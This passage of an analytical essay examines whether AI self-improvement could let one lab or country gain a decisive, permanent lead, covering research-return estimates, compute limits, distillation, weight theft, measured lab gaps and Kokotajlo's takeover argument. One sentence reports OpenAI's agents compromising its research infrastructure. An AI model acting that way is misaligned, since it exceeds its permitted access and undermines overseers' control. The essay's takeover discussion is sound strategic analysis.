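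One can estimate r before AI does the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. For image recognition, the field Eth and Davidson considered most relevant to modern AI, the best estimate was 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. It was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. After allowing for kinds of progress that these figures miss, Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between about 1 and 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers in all these fields had also been getting more computing power every year. That puts p between 0 and 1.5, a range that extends well to either side of the dividing line.

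Both p and the speed at which AI takes over the research matter. Eth and Davidson thought that software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and that full automation might shorten this to a month or two. That speedup alone would raise the ratio for a three-month lead from 1.4 to between 2.8 and 8.

Even if each doubling of capability takes longer than the last, self-improvement can open a large gap for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, making the AI about thirty times as capable in under a year. Suppose a rival automates its own research three months after the leader and follows the same path. The leader is about five times as capable on that day, but less than twice as capable by day 300. If r is 3 instead, the doublings take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 days and so on, and capability in the model goes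 to infinity after about 81 days, before the rival has automated its research.

This is a problem for Yudkowsky's choice between flat and explosive growth. An r of 0.7 is on the flat side of his threshold, but progress in a year like that would still seem fast to the company in second place. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later estimated, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), that a software explosion would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one. At that average speed, a three-month lead amounts to more than nine months of progress at the old rate.

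### Newer estimates

If research labour is measured as a single quantity, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He splits progress into efficiency, or how much research a chip does on tasks that AI can already perform, and capability, or the share of research tasks that AI can perform. An explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit progress, however large the supply of AI labour. The same chips have to cover more tasks if only capability improves.

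Tadepalli calculated a return for each kind of progress, where a return above 1 is enough to keep progress accelerating. His estimates were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide ranges of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52 respectively. An explosion followed in 49% of his simulations. Most of the uncertainty he could resolve comes from the speed of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ tenfold. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

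A return of 1.07 would also produce a slow explosion. In Eth and Davidson's simple model, each doubling would take only about 4% less time than the one before. If the first took a month, growth would not go vertical for almost two years, which would give rivals and governments considerable time to respond.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines the loop as it works today, with people still in it. It multiplies the strengths of the loop's three links: how much algorithms improve when research effort grows, how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve, and how much more research gets done when AI is more capable. If the product is above 1, progress keeps accelerating without any extra people or chips. The first two links are roughly 1 and 6.5, so the third has to be at least 0.15 for the product to reach 1. That means one more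 point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks, must make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on the third link, so they used a survey of Anthropic's staff, who reported that AI had made them about four times as productive by the time of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. They spread that gain over the 16 points that AI had climbed since early 2025 and got about 9% a point. At that rate, each improvement would produce a bit more than half of what it takes to keep the acceleration going. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop weaker still, but they also think the loop is getting stronger.

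Estimates differ on how much AI progress speeds up when staff become more productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one it saw. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects this and estimates that speeding up researchers' work roughly fivefold would be enough. On that view, a real fourfold gain would nearly double the pace, so the fact that nobody has clearly seen such an acceleration is a reason to doubt the survey.

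The two results are compatible. Cunningham and colleagues found that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, and Tadepalli found about even odds that recent trends would eventually make it strong enough. But both results put AI rather close to that threshold, so neither supports Yudkowsky's confidence that a self-improving AI would go straight past the middle cases.

### Chips and slow experiments

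In 2008 Yudkowsky expected good algorithms to matter much more than hardware. He guessed that a desktop computer from 1996 might be able to run a mind about as smart as a human's. On that view, a project that needed only ideas could improve itself in private and very quickly. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson, who had stressed computing power, was closer to right on this point. The current era of AI began in 2012 with the success of AlexNet, an image-recognition program. That success depended on using graphics chips to run a far larger neural network than before. Developers then doubled the computing power they used for training about every six months until 2020.

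If researchers need chips to discover better algorithms, a million extra AI researchers may spend most of their time waiting for them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) gave computing power about two-thirds of the weight in producing AI research. If the number of chips is fixed, more AI labour can then increase research output only through the remaining third. This cuts the returns to software research to about a third of their previous value, which is below 1.

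Eth and Davidson had several replies to this argument. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Small experiments can stand in for large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI researchers could catch bugs before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. And some improvements, such as better prompts or better tools for an existing model, need little computing power.

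But small experiments may miss the improvements that matter most. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithms have recently improved by about 2.5 times a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Some of the best ideas of the past decade may have worked only because the supply of chips kept growing. If that supply were fixed, AI researchers could find an excellent algorithm and have no computer big enough to benefit from it. Studies of how far labour can replace computing power have been inconclusive. A laboratory could learn more by randomly assigning its teams different amounts of labour and computing power, though that would be expensive.

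Whether AI can keep improving through good ideas alone, without more chips, affects who can win as well as how fast. If it can, a small team with slightly better AI could pull away from much richer competitors. If it can't, that team could have better software and still lose to a company with three times as many chips.

Another obstacle is that a new model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson suggest that developers would use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could make the next training run three times shorter and leave a factor of ten for a larger model. Ord accepts this up to a point but shows that it can't continue forever. To reach a vertical limit, the AI has to complete the loop infinitely many times before a fixed date, so the time per round has to shrink quickly towards zero. If a round always takes at least a week, for instance,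 there is no vertical limit, however large each improvement is. The smooth equation leaves this out because it treats improvement as continuous.

Under Ord's correction, capability no longer becomes infinite in finite time, but a leader can still pull further ahead. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months and squares the capability of the one before. Starting from 2, the levels are 2, 4, 16 and 256, so a leader one generation ahead is first 2, then 4, then 16 times as capable as its follower. Ord considers this kind of growth, faster than exponential but never infinite in finite time, normal for a self-improvement loop that moves in steps. He also lists a wider gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind among the dangers of self-improvement, because it makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

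### An explosion spread over many laboratories

Yudkowsky expected the rise to be local as well as fast, with one AI pulling away from the rest of the world, while Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to speed up together. The equation for a single curve can't be used to tell which view is right, because it models only one project.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a number much like the one epidemiologists use for infections. Just as an infection spreads if each case causes more than one new case, AI progress amplifies itself if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. Burtsev calculates the number by multiplying how much a better AI could add to research by the share of that gain that survives testing and training and reaches the next model, then dividing by how quickly research gets harder.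 Spending more money or hiring more people speeds up progress without changing the number, so rapid progress does not prove that AI is improving itself. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, but the change roughly coincided with new training methods and the arrival of reasoning models.

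Improvements at one laboratory can lead to improvements at others. Suppose each advance at any of three laboratories leads to further advances worth 0.6 of the original at that laboratory and 0.3 at each of the other two. No laboratory could sustain an explosion alone, but progress across the group would accelerate because each advance would lead to further advances worth 1.2 times the original in total.

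Burtsev compares three arrangements. In the first, closed laboratories learn a lot from their own work and little from each other. In the second, weaker laboratories share freely. In the third, rival blocs of countries spend more but pass ideas to each other slowly. He measures the time until the first participant reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning competence across many tasks, and then artificial superintelligence (ASI), which is far more capable.

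| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay before a gain feeds back | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.40 | 6.13 |
| Open sharing | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.75 | 2.82 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 8.97 | 4.45 |

The dates are no use as forecasts, because Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism and set the basic pace using surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050. He notes that nobody has directly measured how strong the feedback is or how quickly research gets harder. But the comparison does show that an explosion can happen without any single laboratory controlling it. The move from AGI to ASI is fastest when laboratories share openly, although each would be below the threshold on its own and they can pass it only together. When laboratories stay closed, the leader starts exactly at the threshold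 and pulls ahead gradually.

So the growth step in Yudkowsky's argument works only if the feedback loop is strong and most of the feedback stays inside one organisation. His version and something very close to Hanson's are both possible in Burtsev's model.

### How much AI research AI does now

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Before June, its AI agents had worked fewer hours in total than its human researchers. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every human working day, and the typical researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at public prices. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher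 by March 2028.

Hours of work are a poor measure of research, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Agents did very little of the high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had many more chips than in 2025.

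Anthropic reported similar gains in *When AI builds itself*. In 2024, AI could reproduce research results about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later it had saturated the benchmark. The report also cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test of judgement in which AI and human researchers each decided how to proceed with AI research. Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models from 2025.

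Other tests show more clearly where the loop is strong and where it is weak. In November the research group Epoch AI tried six models, including the two with the highest scores on its index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of its employees, according to its *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). Developers' own reports, which Cunningham and colleagues review, are mixed. AI models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging.

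An optimisation problem comes with a score, so an AI can try a change, check whether the score has improved and try again. Much of AI research is like this, including making code run faster and training cost less, so a self-improvement loop could become strong in this kind of work while AI remained mediocre at choosing what to study. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to produce growth spurts. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in a training run and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that process's computing needs to almost nothing, the whole run becomes only about twice as efficient, and progress then stalls until someone improves the other half. A laboratory that got such a spurt first would gain a lead, but its progress would then stall at the same bottleneck its rivals would later reach.

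Forecasts of when the remaining human work will disappear differ widely. In August 2025, the typical expert in a METR study gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, while the typical superforecaster gave 8%. Effective computing power counts better software as well as more chips. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028.

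A laboratory near the front may also have to pause its work. After OpenAI discovered on 20 July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. If a rival three months behind kept working, a two-week pause would shrink the lead by about 15%.

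## How rivals catch up

Rivals can narrow a leader's lead even while it keeps working, because much of what it learns about building AI eventually reaches them. They can pick up its ideas, copy what its models do, or get similar chips. A single winner becomes likely only if all of this is slow compared with the leader's own progress.

### Borrowed ideas

Publication used to spread new methods almost immediately. In 2017 Google researchers described the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a public paper. A leader can prevent this spread by keeping its methods secret, and the big developers increasingly do. A commentary from Fudan University on Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 to 40. But papers have always helped leaders too. Epoch AI's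 *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the largest laboratories still follow the academic literature.

Rivals can also make a discovery themselves once they know it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), and said little about its training. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed 130 days later with its own reasoning model, R1. By Epoch AI's very rough estimates, training R1 took about a tenth of the computing power used for o1. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because one success persuades everyone else that the effort will pay off. The leader can prevent this only by hiding its success, which would leave it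 with nothing to sell.

Employees know things that papers and products don't reveal, such as which promising experiments failed, and can take that knowledge to a rival within weeks by changing jobs. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, doesn't enforce most non-compete agreements, so the leader's main defence is pay. Junior research scientists at those two companies earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and Epoch AI finds that early-career pay is still about twice as high after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Staff moves may therefore help the leader more than the follower when the two are in different countries, but they probably help whichever laboratory is behind when both are in San Francisco.

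Even if an idea leaked in full on the day of a model's release, a follower would have to train a new model before it could use the idea. That might take three months, and the leader would keep working in the meantime.

### Copied models

A rival can copy a stronger model's skills without learning the methods that produced them. In distillation, a developer collects the stronger model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models. Distillation can start as soon as a model goes on sale, and it doesn't take much text. About 4 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one) are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

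A distilled model is rarely as good as the original, especially if it is much smaller. R1, which uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their makers had in mind, and a developer still has to do its own training by trial and error to get good reasoning across many kinds of task. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower get several times as much out of its computing power. A leader can respond by blocking suspicious accounts or by selling its strongest models only to customers it trusts.

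A rival that steals a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model, gets everything the model can do. The theft could also be very fast. Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot, fills about 1.56 terabytes, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware). A connection of one gigabit per second could transfer that in about three and a half hours. The thief would then need hardware to run the model, and one suggested setup for Kimi K3 has at least 64 AI chips.

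A rival that steals a model's weights still needs to know how to train the next model. But if the stolen model were good at AI research, it could help work that out, so a single theft in the middle of an intelligence explosion might wipe out most of a leader's advantage over a thief with enough chips. Leaders can restrict who has access to the weights and cap how fast data leaves their servers, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that these measures would currently stop a determined state.

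Companies that release open-weight models hand over the same kind of file legally. Leaders rarely release their best models this way, but their followers do, so skills that one company has distilled from the leader can end up with everyone. People with limited hardware can't use them fully. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top of a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. A leader can't stop its rivals from giving their models away. A government might, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

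Followers may themselves stop releasing open models, which would close this route to catching up. Alibaba has shown signs of moving towards closed releases. Meta's chief executive once argued at length for open models, but the company released Muse Spark in April 2026 without its weights. Baidu, however, moved towards open releases after R1's success.

### Chips

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Smuggled chips let a follower run more experiments and train larger models, though they don't give it any know-how. Renting chips in a foreign data centre is easier than smuggling where the law allows it, because no hardware has to cross a border. Closing either route is up to governments, which can tighten export controls and check who rents which chips.

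Epoch AI doubts that the other channels combined make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power, partly because many of them also help the leader. If leader and follower learn from each other and both become twice as efficient, the leader still has ten times the effective computing power. Epoch AI expects the gap between the United States and China to narrow little for two or three years, after which China may be making enough chips of its own.

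### How far behind the followers are

Given that shortage, the followers are surprisingly close. The main estimates measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as a follower's best one. Mozilla uses tests by METR, which measure the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI compared models on its Capabilities Index for each day of the first five months of 2026. It counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model was clearly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on another combined index.

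Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compares hacking skills, as does *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Epoch AI has also compared China with the United States, treating scores within one point as equal.

| Comparison | Source and period | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed | Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
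| Open-weight behind closed | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight behind closed | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| US open-weight behind closed | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 6 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Open-weight behind closed, hacking | AISI, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| China behind the United States | Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |

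These numbers depend a good deal on the method. Epoch AI's estimate of four months would rise to six if an open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed model it was catching. The average difference in scores was 8 points, and the best scores have been rising by about 14 points a year, which also suggests a gap nearer seven months than four.

The gap also depends on the date it is measured, because a follower falls a day further behind every day until it releases something new. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December. Announcements that China has caught up tend to come just after a release. Xataka's *China ha alcanzado a EEUU en IA de frontera* reports that when Kimi K3 appeared in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that the American lead had shrunk to a few weeks.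 Raschka puts that model 95 days behind when its weights came out.

Gaps in scores can make the race look closer still, because they don't measure how long the follower would need to catch up. Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). On Mozilla's measure, closed models led open-weight ones by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing when R1 came out a year later. The lead had grown back to 3.3 points by mid-2026, Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* attributes swings like this to a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new approach, such as reasoning, and the others work out what it did and catch up, until somebody finds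 the next approach.

It isn't clear whether followers are gaining overall. AISI found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI found that the general gap had grown slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy. The forecast deserves more suspicion than Mozilla's estimate of the present gap, which agrees with Epoch's.

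*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, distinguishes how long ago the leader reached its rivals' present level (the backward-looking gap) from how long the rivals will take to reach the leader's present level (the forward-looking gap). All the figures in the table are backward-looking, but a leader hoping to dominate needs to know the forward-looking gap. On Mozilla's figures, closed models reached the present open-weight level 4.4 months ago, but open-weight models would need only about 3.1 months to reach the present closed level, because they are improving faster. If export controls slowed rivals more next year, the forward-looking gap could be much longer than the backward-looking one.

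The field of AI developers has become more crowded near the top. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) studied 422 models from 59 organisations on LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the rating gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, so the narrowing wasn't just a result of leading companies releasing several models each. For every extra 10 points that a developer trailed in a category such as coding or mathematics, its next release tended to gain 4.8 points more in that category.

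Votes by ordinary users may miss differences that matter for AI research. The trend may also not continue. In the model that Raman and colleagues use to explain convergence, each further investment brings a smaller improvement, so the leader slows down and the others close in. A strong self-improvement loop could keep those returns from diminishing.

The top two laboratories are closer than any pair in the table. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it set a record of 174 on Epoch AI's index, five points above the previous best. On 17 November Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, although GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 17 points lower on Epoch's hand-graded tests of its own work. OpenAI can hardly have copied Fable 5.2 in a week. It had presumably been working on its own model for months, with similar resources. If so, better secrecy at Anthropic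 would have made little difference, because preventing leaks mainly helps a leader against followers that depend on them.

### What laboratories hold back

All these comparisons start from a model that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch AI says its estimate may be too low for the same reason. If a closed laboratory waits three months to release a finished model while its open-weight rival publishes immediately, a public gap of four months is a real gap of seven. If the rival also waits three months, the real gap is four months. The real gap is therefore wider than the public one only if the leader holds its models back for longer than its rival does. That is plausible, but nobody outside the companies can measure it.

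Epoch AI gives a second reason to expect a larger gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, plausibly because their developers tune the models more heavily to public tests.

The private gap matters most for a self-improvement loop, because a laboratory can use its best model for research even if no one else can buy it. Holding a model back also protects the lead, since rivals can't distil a model they can't use and may not know there is anything to rediscover. But the laboratory gives up sales, and it needs the money for chips. How long it can afford to forgo those sales was central to an earlier argument about how large a lead has to be.

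### Kokotajlo's thirty years

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had suggested a lead of between about four months and three years.

Kokotajlo started from Paul Christiano's forecast that AI would make the future resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. In this "soft takeoff", many projects advance together and no machine suddenly becomes superintelligent. Kokotajlo argued that a soft takeoff could still produce a single winner, although most people who expected a soft takeoff thought it couldn't. He gave at least a 30% chance that one AI project would still be able to take over the world.

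His first claim was that a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world during the industrial era. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. A squadron of fighter planes could shoot down planes 30 years older until it ran out of ammunition. He thought the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, could probably have beaten everyone at once, though a commenter doubted it would have found enough fuel. On this view, several great powers always stayed roughly level, so no country conquered the world. If change comes 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead did then, and if it comes 100 times faster, a 0.3-year lead should be enough.

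Kokotajlo then tried to show how one project could get that far ahead without out-inventing everyone else combined. Each project can use all the public discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets has the most to build on, so it makes discoveries slightly faster than its rivals and adds to its secrets faster too. He expected leaks and spying to increase much less than the speed of research, because they depend on people and institutions. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. (That example may overstate the leader's chances, because the Soviets had to produce plutonium as well as learn the design, whereas somebody who steals a model's weights needs only chips to run it.) He also thought investors or a government could support the project for about five years, so it wouldn't have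 to sell anything that rivals could copy.

In his scenario, the leader's advantage narrows from a year to six months, but six months of progress by then equals 15 to 150 years at the industrial-era rate. At the speeds he had assumed earlier, it would equal only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would therefore reach the 30-year threshold he set only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the industrial era.

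Christiano argued in reply, in the comments, that a company lets others use its technology because they pay for it, and it spends the money on developing more. A project that refused to sell would have less money for computing power and would fall behind competitors that traded with each other. If its secrets made it far more productive than everyone else, it could take over the world just by selling products. Christiano also thought that AI progress depended more on computing power, energy and data than on a few brilliant people. A project with more computing power than everybody else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending, and would look more like a coalition of states than a company.

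Kokotajlo answered that selling matters in the long run but that AI projects had gone for years without a profit. He came to accept that a boom would make it harder to go without one, since investors rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be relatively poor by the next. Another commenter, Wei Dai, suggested selling access to a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with search. AI companies now do this, though rivals can still learn something from the answers through distillation, if less than they would from a published method.

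Another objection was that the 30-year figure comes from great powers, which already had a sizeable share of the world's resources, while an AI project with a billion dollars a year had about a hundred-thousandth. Kokotajlo replied that Hernán Cortés had started with even less relative to Mexico and ruled it three years later. But Cortés had many thousands of local allies, so he is a better precedent for a small group that exploits divisions than for one that wins by technology alone.

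Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerated. The two men still disagreed about whether a company could do the same.

### The mistake in the argument

Kokotajlo later found an error in his essay. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused the number of secret ideas a leader has with the time a follower needs to catch up. When progress speeds up, a follower needs less time to catch up on the same number of ideas.

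Suppose a follower gains 100 ideas a year and is 300 ideas behind the leader, so the leader is three years ahead. Then the whole field speeds up, and the leader gains 1,000 ideas a year, 900 from public sources and 100 of its own. The follower discovers nothing itself but can use the 900 public ideas. It is still 300 ideas behind, but it now needs only four months to gain that many. After three more years the lead has doubled to 600 ideas, which the follower would need only eight months to gain.

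Kokotajlo had assumed that a project could keep a three-year lead while the world sped up tenfold, when three years would bring as much progress as 30 had before. He now saw that this would be almost as hard as turning a 3-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. The more widely progress is spread, the harder it is for anyone to keep a long lead. He recommended that LessWrong, the forum where he had posted the essay, exclude it from its review of the best posts of 2019. When a reader objected that the main claim had survived, he agreed that a soft takeoff could still lead to a decisive advantage, but thought that his argument now supported nearly the opposite conclusion.

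He didn't give up the idea entirely. If a single corporation did 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought that would probably be enough. He also thought a small organisation might gain control of a large one, for example if a company used advanced technology to lobby its way into control of the American government. And he still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past, because spying and leaks might not speed up as much as AI.

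### The same months, a larger ratio

The correction makes the share of progress that a leader keeps to itself matter much more than its head start. Kokotajlo compares projects that keep all their progress private to two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The second car stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the progress is public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap shrinks quickly.

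The measurements so far don't clearly fit either picture. If most of the recent acceleration on Epoch's index came from shared ideas, the gap in months should have shrunk. China's gap has shrunk from its 14-month peak in May 2024, but the gap between open-weight and closed models has grown from three months to four. Perhaps the leaders keep enough of their progress private to maintain their lead. Followers may also be unable to get much closer, because even with a perfect copy of the leader's ideas, they would need months to train a model.

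If AI progress speeds up, a constant lag in months means a growing ratio between the capabilities of leaders and followers. Mozilla calculates that closed models can currently handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models can, which is what a 4.4-month lag produces when capability doubles every 5.5 months. If capability doubled every month, the same lag would mean closed models could handle tasks 21 times as long. Epoch AI thinks leading companies could also extend their lead in months over the next few years, even if their share of chips stays the same, because they can run more copies of the best AI on their own research. It describes that advantage as noticeable at most for now.

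## How an economic lead could become permanent

A lead of a few months can have lasting effects if it makes the leader richer. If better AI brings in more income, and that income buys more chips and factories, the leader could keep pulling ahead even after rivals have copied all its ideas. A company might do this by driving its competitors out of business, and a country by growing faster than all others until the rest of the world's economy is tiny by comparison.

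### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two or more firms could. Water supply is a standard example, since a second set of pipes would cost as much as the first and reach the same houses. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the most capable AI models also tend toward natural monopoly, because training a model costs a great deal and each answer costs very little. If a company spends $10 billion a year on training and $100 a year on serving each of its 100 million customers, its total cost is $200 per customer. If two companies split those customers evenly, each has to pay for training, and the cost rises to $300 per customer.

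Vipra and Korinek added that one model can write code, plan holidays and edit documents, so a company that sells it for one purpose can cheaply enter the next market. Early entrants also secure scarce chips, data and engineers. They thought a single producer would be most efficient, leaving aside the power this would give its owner. They expected strong competition only among models behind the frontier. Their view fitted the market of 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead. At the end of that year, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, together received 69% of spending on generative AI, while Google DeepMind received 7%.

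*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes a very different market from the one in the two economists' first version, 14 months earlier. They counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought the leading companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

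Korinek and Vipra still thought the market could tip towards one seller. Many Internet platforms also began with years of fierce competition and heavy losses, until most competitors gave up and the survivors raised their profits. The pair asked whether the forces that tipped those markets were present in AI.

The fixed costs of staying at the AI frontier are certainly rising. Suppose customers pay AI companies $60 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and each company must spend $10 billion a year to stay at the frontier. The market can support six companies. If that fixed cost rises to $30 billion, the market can support only two, unless customers also spend more. Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

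Network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it, are much weaker in AI than in social networks. Someone who uses ChatGPT gains little when a neighbour signs up. Inertia matters more, because people who pay a flat monthly fee for one chatbot have little reason to pay for a second. A competitor therefore has to be noticeably better to win them over.

Users' conversations also provide training data, so a popular model could improve faster and become more popular still. Korinek and Vipra did not think user data was the main source of improvement. They also cited work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that a lagging firm can benefit more than the leader from such learning if extra data soon stops helping. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives the effect more weight. In its model, the outcome depends on how much a company's AI improves through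 use relative to how quickly its data goes out of date. Above a certain ratio, the industry tends towards monopoly even if no company behaves unfairly. The paper predicts that AI will cross that threshold as developers rely more on human feedback and AI-generated data.

Korinek and Vipra added one force that older platforms lacked, the self-improvement loop. They thought that a strong enough loop could create a large monopoly.

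### The leader lost its lead

OpenAI had the early start, the famous product and the most users, but Anthropic still overtook it in revenue. OpenAI earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. By the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic was earning far more than OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Revenue Growth Reportedly Slows As Anthropic Pulls Ahead*. The annualised figures below scale a company's recent revenue up to a full year. The 2025 figures come from Jacobs's *OpenAI's hype vs Anthropic's strategy*, and the latest come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) and Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

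| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025, annualised | $13 billion | $7 billion |
| April to June 2026, actual revenue | $6.7 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Autumn 2026, annualised | About $50 billion (end of November) | $81 billion (end of October) |

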